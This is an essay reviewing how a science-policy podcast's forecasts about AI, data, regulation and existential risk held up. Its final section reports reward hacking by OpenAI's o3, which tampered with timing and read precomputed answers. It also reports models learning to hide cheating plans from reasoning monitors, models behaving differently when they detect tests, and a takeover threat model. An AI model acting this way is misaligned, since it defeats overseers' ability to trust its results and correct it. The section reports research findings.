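The guest on episode 31 was Kelly Bronson of the University of Ottawa, who studies data-driven farming. The title of Bronson's book, *The Immaculate Conception of Data* (2022), mocks the belief that data come into the world untouched by human choices. People decide which crops a sensor measures and who may see the results. Bronson found that companies had built their tools mostly for big farms growing crops such as maize and soybeans, so a grower with twenty kinds of vegetable got little from them. Activists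 who made open-source tools for small farms opposed those companies but often shared their faith that more data would fix farming.

Large farms can see real benefits, and so can their neighbours. The machinery maker Deere reported that farmers who used its camera-guided sprayers in 2024 cut their herbicide use by 59 per cent on average. The figure is Deere's own, but using less herbicide is good for people downstream regardless of who owns the data.

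### Whose values?

In episode 32 the hosts discussed how hard it is to make AI and gene editing reflect human values. Their guest, the anthropologist Amy Moran-Thomas, had written about the pulse oximeter, a clip that shines light through a finger to estimate blood oxygen. It tends to read too high on dark skin. After her article appeared in 2020, doctors at the University of Michigan compared oximeter readings with blood tests. Among patients whose oximeter reading looked safe, the blood test showed dangerously low oxygen in about 12 per cent of Black patients and 4 per cent of white patients. Okerlund and colleagues, who used the device as one of their precedents, wrongly called the study a randomised trial. It used existing hospital records, but its finding was sound.

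The manufacturers had not tested the oximeter on enough people with dark skin, so it missed sick Black patients, though presumably nobody intended this. A language model can similarly acquire an unintended bias from the text that developers collect and the people they pay to judge its answers. Yan Tao and colleagues (2024) compared answers from five OpenAI models with surveys from 107 countries and territories, and found that the models' values were closest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. When the researchers told the newer models to answer as a person from a particular country would, the match improved for 71 to 81 per cent of the countries and territories, but users have to know to give that instruction.

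### The call for a pause

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter about AI development. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it, including Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The signatories asked every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and said governments should impose a moratorium if the labs would not agree quickly. They argued mainly that the labs were racing to build systems that nobody, including the builders, could understand, predict or reliably control. They wanted the labs to use the pause to write shared safety rules that outside experts would check.

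The hosts discussed the letter in episode 33. According to the notes, *Abortion Politics, a Moratorium on Generative AI, and the Meaning of Emergency* (2023), they "wrestle with" the calls for a moratorium, but the notes do not show whether either host supported one. Some critics of the AI companies did not support a moratorium. Gebru, Bender and two co-authors replied that the letter was itself hype because it focused on imagined powerful minds and left out exploited workers and the companies' taking of other people's work.

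No lab stopped. The funders of SPICE, the geoengineering project, were able to delay its balloon trial because they were paying for it, and nobody had similar power over OpenAI or Google. The signatories also had not said what would count as success after six months. But their worry about control has held up better than the charge of hype. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without showing their reasoning.

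The institute behind the letter went further in October 2025, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported it. A company finally paused on its own in November 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026) that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days. If the forecasters are right, the signatories had good reason to insist that all the labs stop together.

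In episode 34, a month after discussing the letter, the hosts discussed how to regulate generative AI and in vitro gametogenesis, the attempt to make eggs and sperm from stem cells. Nobody had yet made a human baby from such cells, so regulators could still act before anyone did. They were already late with generative AI. A year earlier, Okerlund and colleagues had found no law anywhere that dealt specifically with language models.

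### From the Turing test to the Weizenbaum test

For episode 35, in September 2023, the hosts asked students what is wrong with using the Turing test to evaluate AI. Alan Turing proposed in 1950 that a machine should count as intelligent if a person exchanging messages with it could not tell it from a human. The episode notes, *The Long, Hot AI Summer, India's Space Mission, and Addressing Inequality* (2023), point to "We need a Weizenbaum test for AI", an article Stilgoe had published in *Science* the month before. In it, he proposed judging AI by its public value.

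Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote the chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s, which mostly turned people's statements into questions. He meant to show how shallow such a conversation was, but his own secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. He spent much of his later career arguing that there are things computers should not do even if they can.

Machines have since passed Turing's test. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen (2025) had people chat for five minutes with a human and a machine at the same time and then pick the human. Participants picked GPT-4.5 73 per cent of the time when it was instructed to play a particular kind of young person. They picked GPT-4o, which had no such instructions, 21 per cent of the time and ELIZA, a far less capable program, 23 per cent, so the test evidently measures acting at least as much as intelligence.

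The AI tutor from the discussion of responsible innovation best illustrates Stilgoe's test. Its public value depends on whether pupils learn more, which of them do, and what the school gives up to pay for it. Whether they mistake it for a teacher hardly matters. One Laptop per Child would have failed this test on the evidence from Peru. Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal argued similarly about mathematics in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Terence Tao and colleagues, September 2026). They accepted that AI can solve major problems, but said that the real goal is understanding, which the companies' race to solve famous problems harms.

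Judging a technology by its public value is hard in practice because much of the evidence arrives only after people have started using it, and they may disagree about what it is worth. The Kenyan workers' labelling made ChatGPT safer for a very large number of users but badly hurt a few dozen people. The public value test does not settle how to weigh that benefit against that harm, although better pay and counselling would have made the choice much easier. It also cannot replace tests of ability, because a regulator needs to know what a system can do before judging what it might do to people.

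### How the other forecasts held up

**Personal data.** The team was right about the companies' appetite for personal data but wrong to expect the public to become cautious about sharing it. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that more than a million users a week had conversations with ChatGPT that showed signs of suicidal planning. Shayne Longpre and colleagues (2024) did find caution among website owners, who in a single year had put restrictions on more than a quarter of the most important sources in a widely used collection of training text.

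The forecast about institutions and blame was among the best. In August 2025 OpenAI offered ChatGPT to American federal agencies for $1 each for a year. That same month the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT, sued the company. In its reply to the court, OpenAI argued that his death was due at least in part to his "misuse" of the product. OpenAI had introduced parental controls by then, so it did more than deflect blame, but its argument closely resembles those the team had collected from carmakers and Boeing.

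Mahmud Omar and colleagues (2025) gave nine language models 1,000 emergency cases and changed only the description of the patient. The models recommended advanced scans more often for patients described as rich, and mental health assessments more often for some marginalised groups. Okerlund and colleagues had predicted this sort of biased medical advice. They also expected translation to be poor even between English and Chinese, but language models now translate well between major languages. Small languages have done worse. Jacob Judah reported in *MIT Technology Review* in September 2025 that faulty machine translations had filled the Greenlandic Wikipedia, and that the man who ran it had asked for it to be closed.

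The team's precedent for AI's effect on work was the genetic counsellor, who lost routine cases to mail-order tests and kept the difficult ones. The evidence so far mostly fits. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026), found no general loss of jobs. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. The precedent may help to explain this gap, since beginners usually learn on routine cases. The team also expected workers to resist, and in 2023 Hollywood's screenwriters struck for 148 days and won limits on studios' use of AI.

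**Shared reality and authorship.** The evidence on shared reality is mixed. Thomas Costello and colleagues (2024) had people discuss with GPT-4 a conspiracy theory they believed, and their belief fell by about 20 per cent on average and stayed lower for at least two months. But Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than humans did. The suspicion about authorship did arrive. Universities now buy software to detect the use of generative AI, and students buy software to disguise it. In a 2025 survey by Britain's Higher Education Policy Institute, 88 per cent of students said they had used generative AI for assessed work.

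**Science.** The team thought publishers would build AI tools on their own collections, as Elsevier has done, and would probably not sell their texts to big technology companies. But in 2024 Microsoft agreed to pay Informa, which owns the publisher Taylor & Francis, an initial $10 million for its texts. The team's doubts about AI's ability to judge new research have held up better. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose the better of two AI safety proposals. The best model agreed with experts 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for humans. Reviewers use AI anyway. Pangram Labs, which sells detection software, estimated that AI had written 21 per cent of the reviews for ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference.

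## Company power, regulation and existential risk, 2020 to 2024

Between 2020 and 2024 the hosts discussed legislators, technology workers, company boards and regulators as groups that might make companies act on correct forecasts of harm.

### Legislators, employees and machine-breakers

On 29 July 2020 the heads of Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google testified by video to a US House of Representatives committee that was investigating whether their companies had grown too powerful. The committee had obtained emails from 2012 in which Mark Zuckerberg and his finance chief discussed buying Instagram partly to neutralise a competitor. The hosts talked about the hearings in episode 9. According to the notes in My Podcast Data, they also recommended a Pew Research Center survey in which 72 per cent of American adults said social media companies had too much power and influence in politics.

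Competition law moved more slowly than the technology. The government sued Facebook, now Meta, over Instagram, but public opinion and embarrassing emails were not enough to win the case. The government lost in November 2025 because the judge found that TikTok and YouTube had become real competitors. Another judge ruled in 2024 that Google had an illegal monopoly in search, but a year later he refused to make it sell its Chrome browser, partly because chatbots had begun to compete with search engines.

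Ben Tarnoff, a co-founder of *Logic* magazine, was more interested in the people who make the products. The readings for his interview on The Received Wisdom, *Risk, Freedom, and the Power of Tech Labor ft. Ben Tarnoff* (2021), include *Voices from the Valley*, for which he and Moira Weigel interviewed engineers, a cook and a massage therapist at technology companies. Tarnoff thinks these workers should organise together. The best-known success of tech worker organising came in 2018, when thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons.

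The protest worked because good engineers were hard to replace. In April 2024 Google fired about 50 employees after protests against a cloud contract with the Israeli government, and in February 2025 it dropped its promise about weapons. By August 2026, The Nation's *How Mass Layoffs Changed Working in Tech* described technology workers as "barely hanging on".

For episode 39, Stilgoe interviewed the journalist Brian Merchant, whose *Blood in the Machine* (2023) is a history of the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines from 1811. Merchant claims that they objected to how employers used the machines and who gained, although people now call somebody a Luddite for disliking machines. "Luddism is about questioning who machinery serves," he said in an interview excerpted in *On Being a Luddite*.

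The claim fits Nottinghamshire well, because the stocking frame was more than 200 years old by then and the knitters had worked on it all their lives. They were angry with employers who used wide frames to make shoddy stockings, hired untrained workers and cut pay, and they often spared the frames of employers who paid the agreed rates. The claim fits Yorkshire less well, because the croppers there, who trimmed woollen cloth with heavy shears, attacked new machines that did their job. Parliament made frame-breaking a hanging offence, and in January 1813 the authorities at York hanged 17 men.

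The economic historian Joel Mokyr argued in *The Lever of Riches* (1990) that Britain industrialised first partly because its government sided with innovators against people like the croppers. If the croppers had won, their great-grandchildren would probably have been poorer. But Robert Allen (2009) calculated that output per British worker rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12 per cent. Wages then grew quickly, but too late to help a man who had lost his trade in 1812. Mokyr's argument is a good reason to allow the machines, but it doesn't justify leaving the croppers with nothing. Some of them had proposed a tax on machine-finished cloth to support the men the machines put out of work.

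One study question for The Received Wisdom's *The Politics of Air Pollution, Ozempic, and Luddism ft. Brian Merchant* (2024) is how the arguments of today's technology companies parallel those of the old industrialists, which assumes that they do. Merchant thinks so too. The introduction to Bateman and Merchant (2026) sums up his view of AI at work as a power struggle between bosses and workers rather than a technological revolution. It is surely both. An employer can use the threat of AI to hold down pay even when the software is poor, but the threat is much stronger when the software can do the job. Like the Nottinghamshire knitters, the Hollywood screenwriters who won limits on studios' use of AI in 2023 bargained over the terms on which the technology could be used.

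### Founders and a failed dismissal

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, about $8 billion short of what it owed customers. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had let his trading firm spend their deposits. A jury convicted him of fraud a year later, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison. He had said he was getting rich to give the money away. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation in the effective altruism movement, had described him as the largest single source of funding committed to the movement's projects. He had also invested $500 million in the AI company Anthropic.

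In The Received Wisdom's *The Future of Academic Culture, Cryptocurrency, and Abortion ft. Aziza Ahmed* (2022), the hosts promise to discuss "the bizarre logics of effective altruism" but don't say which logics they mean. Effective altruism is the attempt to use evidence and careful reasoning to find out how to do the most good with one's time or money, and then to do it. Much of it is not bizarre. Giving out mosquito nets saves a life for about $5,000, so a person who gives away a tenth of a good salary can save about one life a year.

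The reasoning gets stranger when people multiply small probabilities by enormous stakes. In March 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen asked Bankman-Fried about a bet with a 51 per cent chance of creating a second Earth and a 49 per cent chance of destroying everything. Bankman-Fried was willing to play repeatedly. Each round increases the average number of Earths by 2 per cent (0.51 × 2 = 1.02). After ten rounds the average is 1.22 Earths, but the chance that anybody is still alive is about 1 in 840.

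Defenders of effective altruism reply that its principles forbid what Bankman-Fried did. In a book published three months before FTX collapsed, William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, warned against doing harm for the sake of a better outcome. 80,000 Hours withdrew its praise of Bankman-Fried within days of the collapse. A person can also want a donation to work without being a utilitarian, though Podmasters' *Effective Altruism* describes the movement as based on utilitarianism, the view that only consequences matter.

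This defends the ideas well but the leaders less well. *Time* reported in March 2023 that former colleagues of Bankman-Fried had warned several of the leaders about his conduct years earlier. In Clearer Thinking's *What should the Effective Altruism movement learn from the SBF/FTX scandal?* (2024), MacAskill was still answering questions about which warning signs people should have noticed.

Episode 36, whose title includes the phrase "the Problems with Tech Biographies", covered new biographies of Bankman-Fried and Elon Musk. One problem is that writers depend on their subjects for access. Walter Isaacson followed Musk for two years and then had to correct his account of Musk denying Ukraine satellite internet for an attack near Crimea. Many reviewers thought Michael Lewis was too ready to believe Bankman-Fried. A book about a founder's character also tends to neglect the directors, investors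 and officials who could have stopped him.

OpenAI's directors tried to stop a founder on 17 November 2023, when they dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. One director, Helen Toner, later said the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. The directors ran a non-profit that controlled the company and had a duty to put humanity before investors, an arrangement that was, on paper, among the strongest safeguards at any technology company.

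It failed within five days. Microsoft, the largest investor, offered jobs to the whole staff, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to accept. Altman returned and, as Wright recounts in *The Sam Altman Paradox*, most of the board left. Tarnoff had hoped that technology workers would use their collective power, and these employees used theirs to bring back their chief executive. Many of them were also about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at $86 billion.

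The hosts discussed Altman in episode 37 and put *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which the investor Marc Andreessen had published a month before Altman's dismissal, on the reading list. Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz discuss its case for technology as a source of growth and abundance in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2023). In the manifesto itself, Andreessen goes further, writing that slowing AI will lead to deaths and that preventing a life-saving AI from existing is a form of murder. His list of enemies includes "tech ethics", "social responsibility" and "existential risk".

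The headline of Jones (2023), in *Silicon Valley rushes to save the case for techno-optimism*, called the manifesto a hallucination. That is too dismissive, because people do die when a cure comes late. But the argument includes the deaths that delay would cause and not any that haste would cause, which nobody would accept as a basis for approving a drug.

### Rules for automated systems

In October 2021 Alondra Nelson, a sociologist then at the White House science office, and her colleague Eric Lander asked the public in *WIRED* what an AI bill of rights should contain. The hosts discussed the proposal in episode 21. Nelson described the process in *Thick Alignment and the Future of AI Governance* (Nelson and Green, 2026). The *WIRED* article gave a White House email address, but it received fewer messages than her team had expected. The team also spent two hours every Tuesday talking to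 anyone who wanted to, including rabbis and high school students.

The *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* followed in October 2022. It has five principles: systems should be safe and effective, they should not discriminate, people's data should be private, people should know when a system is making a decision about them, and they should be able to reach a human instead. Nelson admits none of this was new to specialists, but she thought it mattered that the White House was saying it, in language anyone could follow.

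Most of the blueprint was never enforceable, as *What Biden's Top A.I. Thinker Concluded We Should Do* points out, so President Trump had nothing to repeal when he returned to office in January 2025, but his staff removed it from the White House website. Teachers still use it, and Nelson calls it "civic infrastructure" because someone stuck in an endless automated phone menu can point to it and say that things should be different. This is useful, but much less so than a right to sue.

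President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 had more force. It required companies to report safety tests on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it told federal agencies to act against discrimination by algorithms in areas such as housing and welfare. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. His administration kept the institute that Biden had set up to test AI models, but removed "safety" from its name in June 2025. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge states' AI laws. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *When Did Common Sense AI Policy Become Radical?* remarks on how quickly interest in regulation faded.

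Two days after Biden signed the order, Britain opened a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, the subject of Chatham House's *Can world leaders regulate AI before it’s too late?* (2023). The European Union and twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a non-binding declaration that AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. Summits followed in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, and by Paris the organisers had replaced "safety" in the title with "action". The Labour government promised in July 2024 to regulate the most powerful models but had introduced no bill by the end of 2025. The summit's most durable result is the testing body that Britain launched there, now called the AI Security Institute, which still tests the leading companies' models.

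### The Post Office scandal

According to the notes to episode 38, the hosts discussed why Britain's Post Office scandal "matters for regulating AI". The notes don't include their reasons, but the reading list has Madeleine Elish's article on the moral crumple zone, and the scandal fits her idea closely.

From 1999 the Post Office installed an accounting system called Horizon, made by Fujitsu, in its branches. PBS's *Gwyneth Hughes, Mr Bates vs The Post Office* explains that the people who ran the branches had to make up any shortfall under their contracts. Horizon showed shortfalls that did not exist. Jo Hamilton, who had a village shop in Hampshire, watched one double from £2,000 to £4,000 while she followed the helpline's instructions. She pleaded guilty to false accounting to avoid a charge of theft. British courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon.

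The courts could have asked whether Horizon was right. In *Computer says ‘guilty’*, Green (2021) quotes the barrister Paul Marshall, who says that lawyers and judges routinely treated its output as fact. The law encouraged this after 1999, when Parliament abolished the rule that prosecutors had to show a computer was working properly. Courts then presumed that it was unless the defendant produced evidence of a fault. Hamilton could hardly do that, because Fujitsu and the Post Office had the error records.

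Horizon was ordinary software, so a law that covered only AI would not have applied to it. Nelson's blueprint would have, because it covers any automated system that affects people's rights. AI makes the problem harder because nobody can fully trace why a large language model gave a particular answer, while Fujitsu's engineers could trace many of Horizon's bugs once they looked. Parliament quashed most of the convictions in May 2024. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for views on changing the presumption that computers work correctly, which was still in force.

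### Thin and thick alignment

Nelson returned to the podcast for the same episode. Its reading list includes *AI safety on whose terms?*, which she and the philosopher Seth Lazar published in *Science* in July 2023. They argued that companies and governments were treating safety as a technical problem, even as companies cut the teams that dealt with harm from existing products. In their view, a system's safety depends on the people and institutions around it. A model that does exactly what its developer wants can still hurt people who had no say in that goal. Horizon, for example, hurt people while recovering money as the Post Office wanted.

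Nelson has since developed this into what she calls thick alignment. She told Green that the technical work on alignment is "thin" because it checks that a range of inputs gives reliable outputs but mostly leaves out how people will live with the product. The word "thick" comes from the anthropologist Clifford Geertz, who wanted researchers to describe a custom in its full setting before explaining it. Nelson's example is a chatbot that passes its safety tests and then becomes a lonely teenager's therapist. She says developers could have predicted this if they had consulted more widely before release.

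Nelson's model is the Human Genome Project, which paid for research on the ethical, legal and social effects of genetics. When He Jiankui announced in 2018 that babies had been born from embryos whose genes he had edited, scientists around the world condemned him almost at once because they had already debated the ethics of such editing, though Nelson concedes that they had not prevented it.

She also argues that companies should want thick alignment because people won't widely adopt a technology that half of them distrust. This has not held up, as more than a billion people now use AI. A more serious problem is that thick alignment depends on thin alignment. Even if a community agrees on exactly how a chatbot should treat teenagers, the agreement is useless unless the developer can make the chatbot follow it.

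### The dispute over existential risk

On 18 March 2024, Stilgoe presented *How real is the existential threat from AI?*, a half-hour BBC Radio 4 programme about the fear that developers will lose control of AI altogether. It examined where the idea of an existential risk from AI had come from, and why so much money was being spent on it instead of on regulation and the threats to jobs and copyright. In its billing, the BBC called the problem unreal and said that Terminator-style threats "do not currently exist", but those may not be Stilgoe's words. The title of his article in *Science* that spring, *Technological risks are not the end of the world*, is a better guide to his own opinion. The hosts discussed the programme in episode 39, but the notes do not record whether Parthasarathy agreed with it.

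No such machine existed in March 2024, as the billing said, but this is a weak objection to a warning about the future. The first step in Stilgoe's own framework for responsible innovation is to ask "what if?" while there is still time to change course. He could answer that anticipation should cover plausible futures, and that a few wealthy technologists should not choose which ones count. That would be a fair point about who chooses, but it would not settle how likely the danger is.

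Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, put the chance of an AI takeover at 22 per cent in *My views on "doom"* (2023). His essay *What failure looks like* (2019) described AI systems that pursue what people can measure at the expense of what people actually want. Developers train models by rewarding high scores, and a model can get a high score either by doing the task well or by fooling whoever grades it. As models become more capable, they get better at fooling graders. A very capable system trained in this way might then deceive or disable the people in charge of it, even without hating them, because they could keep it from getting a higher score. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks won a Nobel Prize, has warned since he left Google in 2023 that superintelligence may come sooner than he once expected and that nobody knows how to keep it under control.

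METR, a group that evaluates AI models, described some of this behaviour in a real model in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025). It had given OpenAI's o3 automatically scored programming tasks. In one task, o3 was supposed to make code run faster. Instead it found the correct answer that the scoring program had already calculated, and tampered with the timing so that its own code seemed fast.

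Telling the model not to cheat had little effect. Yet when METR asked o3 whether cheating matched the user's intentions, it answered no. The model could recognise the cheating and did it anyway, which suggests that understanding what people want is not enough to make AI behave well. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (March 2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found that penalising a model for planning to cheat in its written reasoning could teach it to hide the plan and keep cheating.

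Cheating on a programming task is a long way from a takeover. Anthropic also reported that its Claude 4 models, released in May 2025, cheated much less often than Claude Sonnet 3.7. But a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, produced text saying it was being tested more often than its predecessors did, so it is hard to know how much newer models have improved and how much they simply behave better when they detect a test. Some researchers also thought there was plenty of time. In Dwarkesh Patel's *AGI is still 30 years away* (April 2025), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu argued that full automation of work was decades away. But in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of control was still 5 per cent.

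Stilgoe's programme also raised the question of whether this fear takes money and attention from work on present harms. In the United States it mostly did not. Biden's order dealt with both dangerous models and discrimination, Trump revoked both parts together, and Andreessen had listed both causes as enemies. Britain better supports Stilgoe's concern. When ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute in February 2025, they said it would concentrate on serious security risks and not work on bias.
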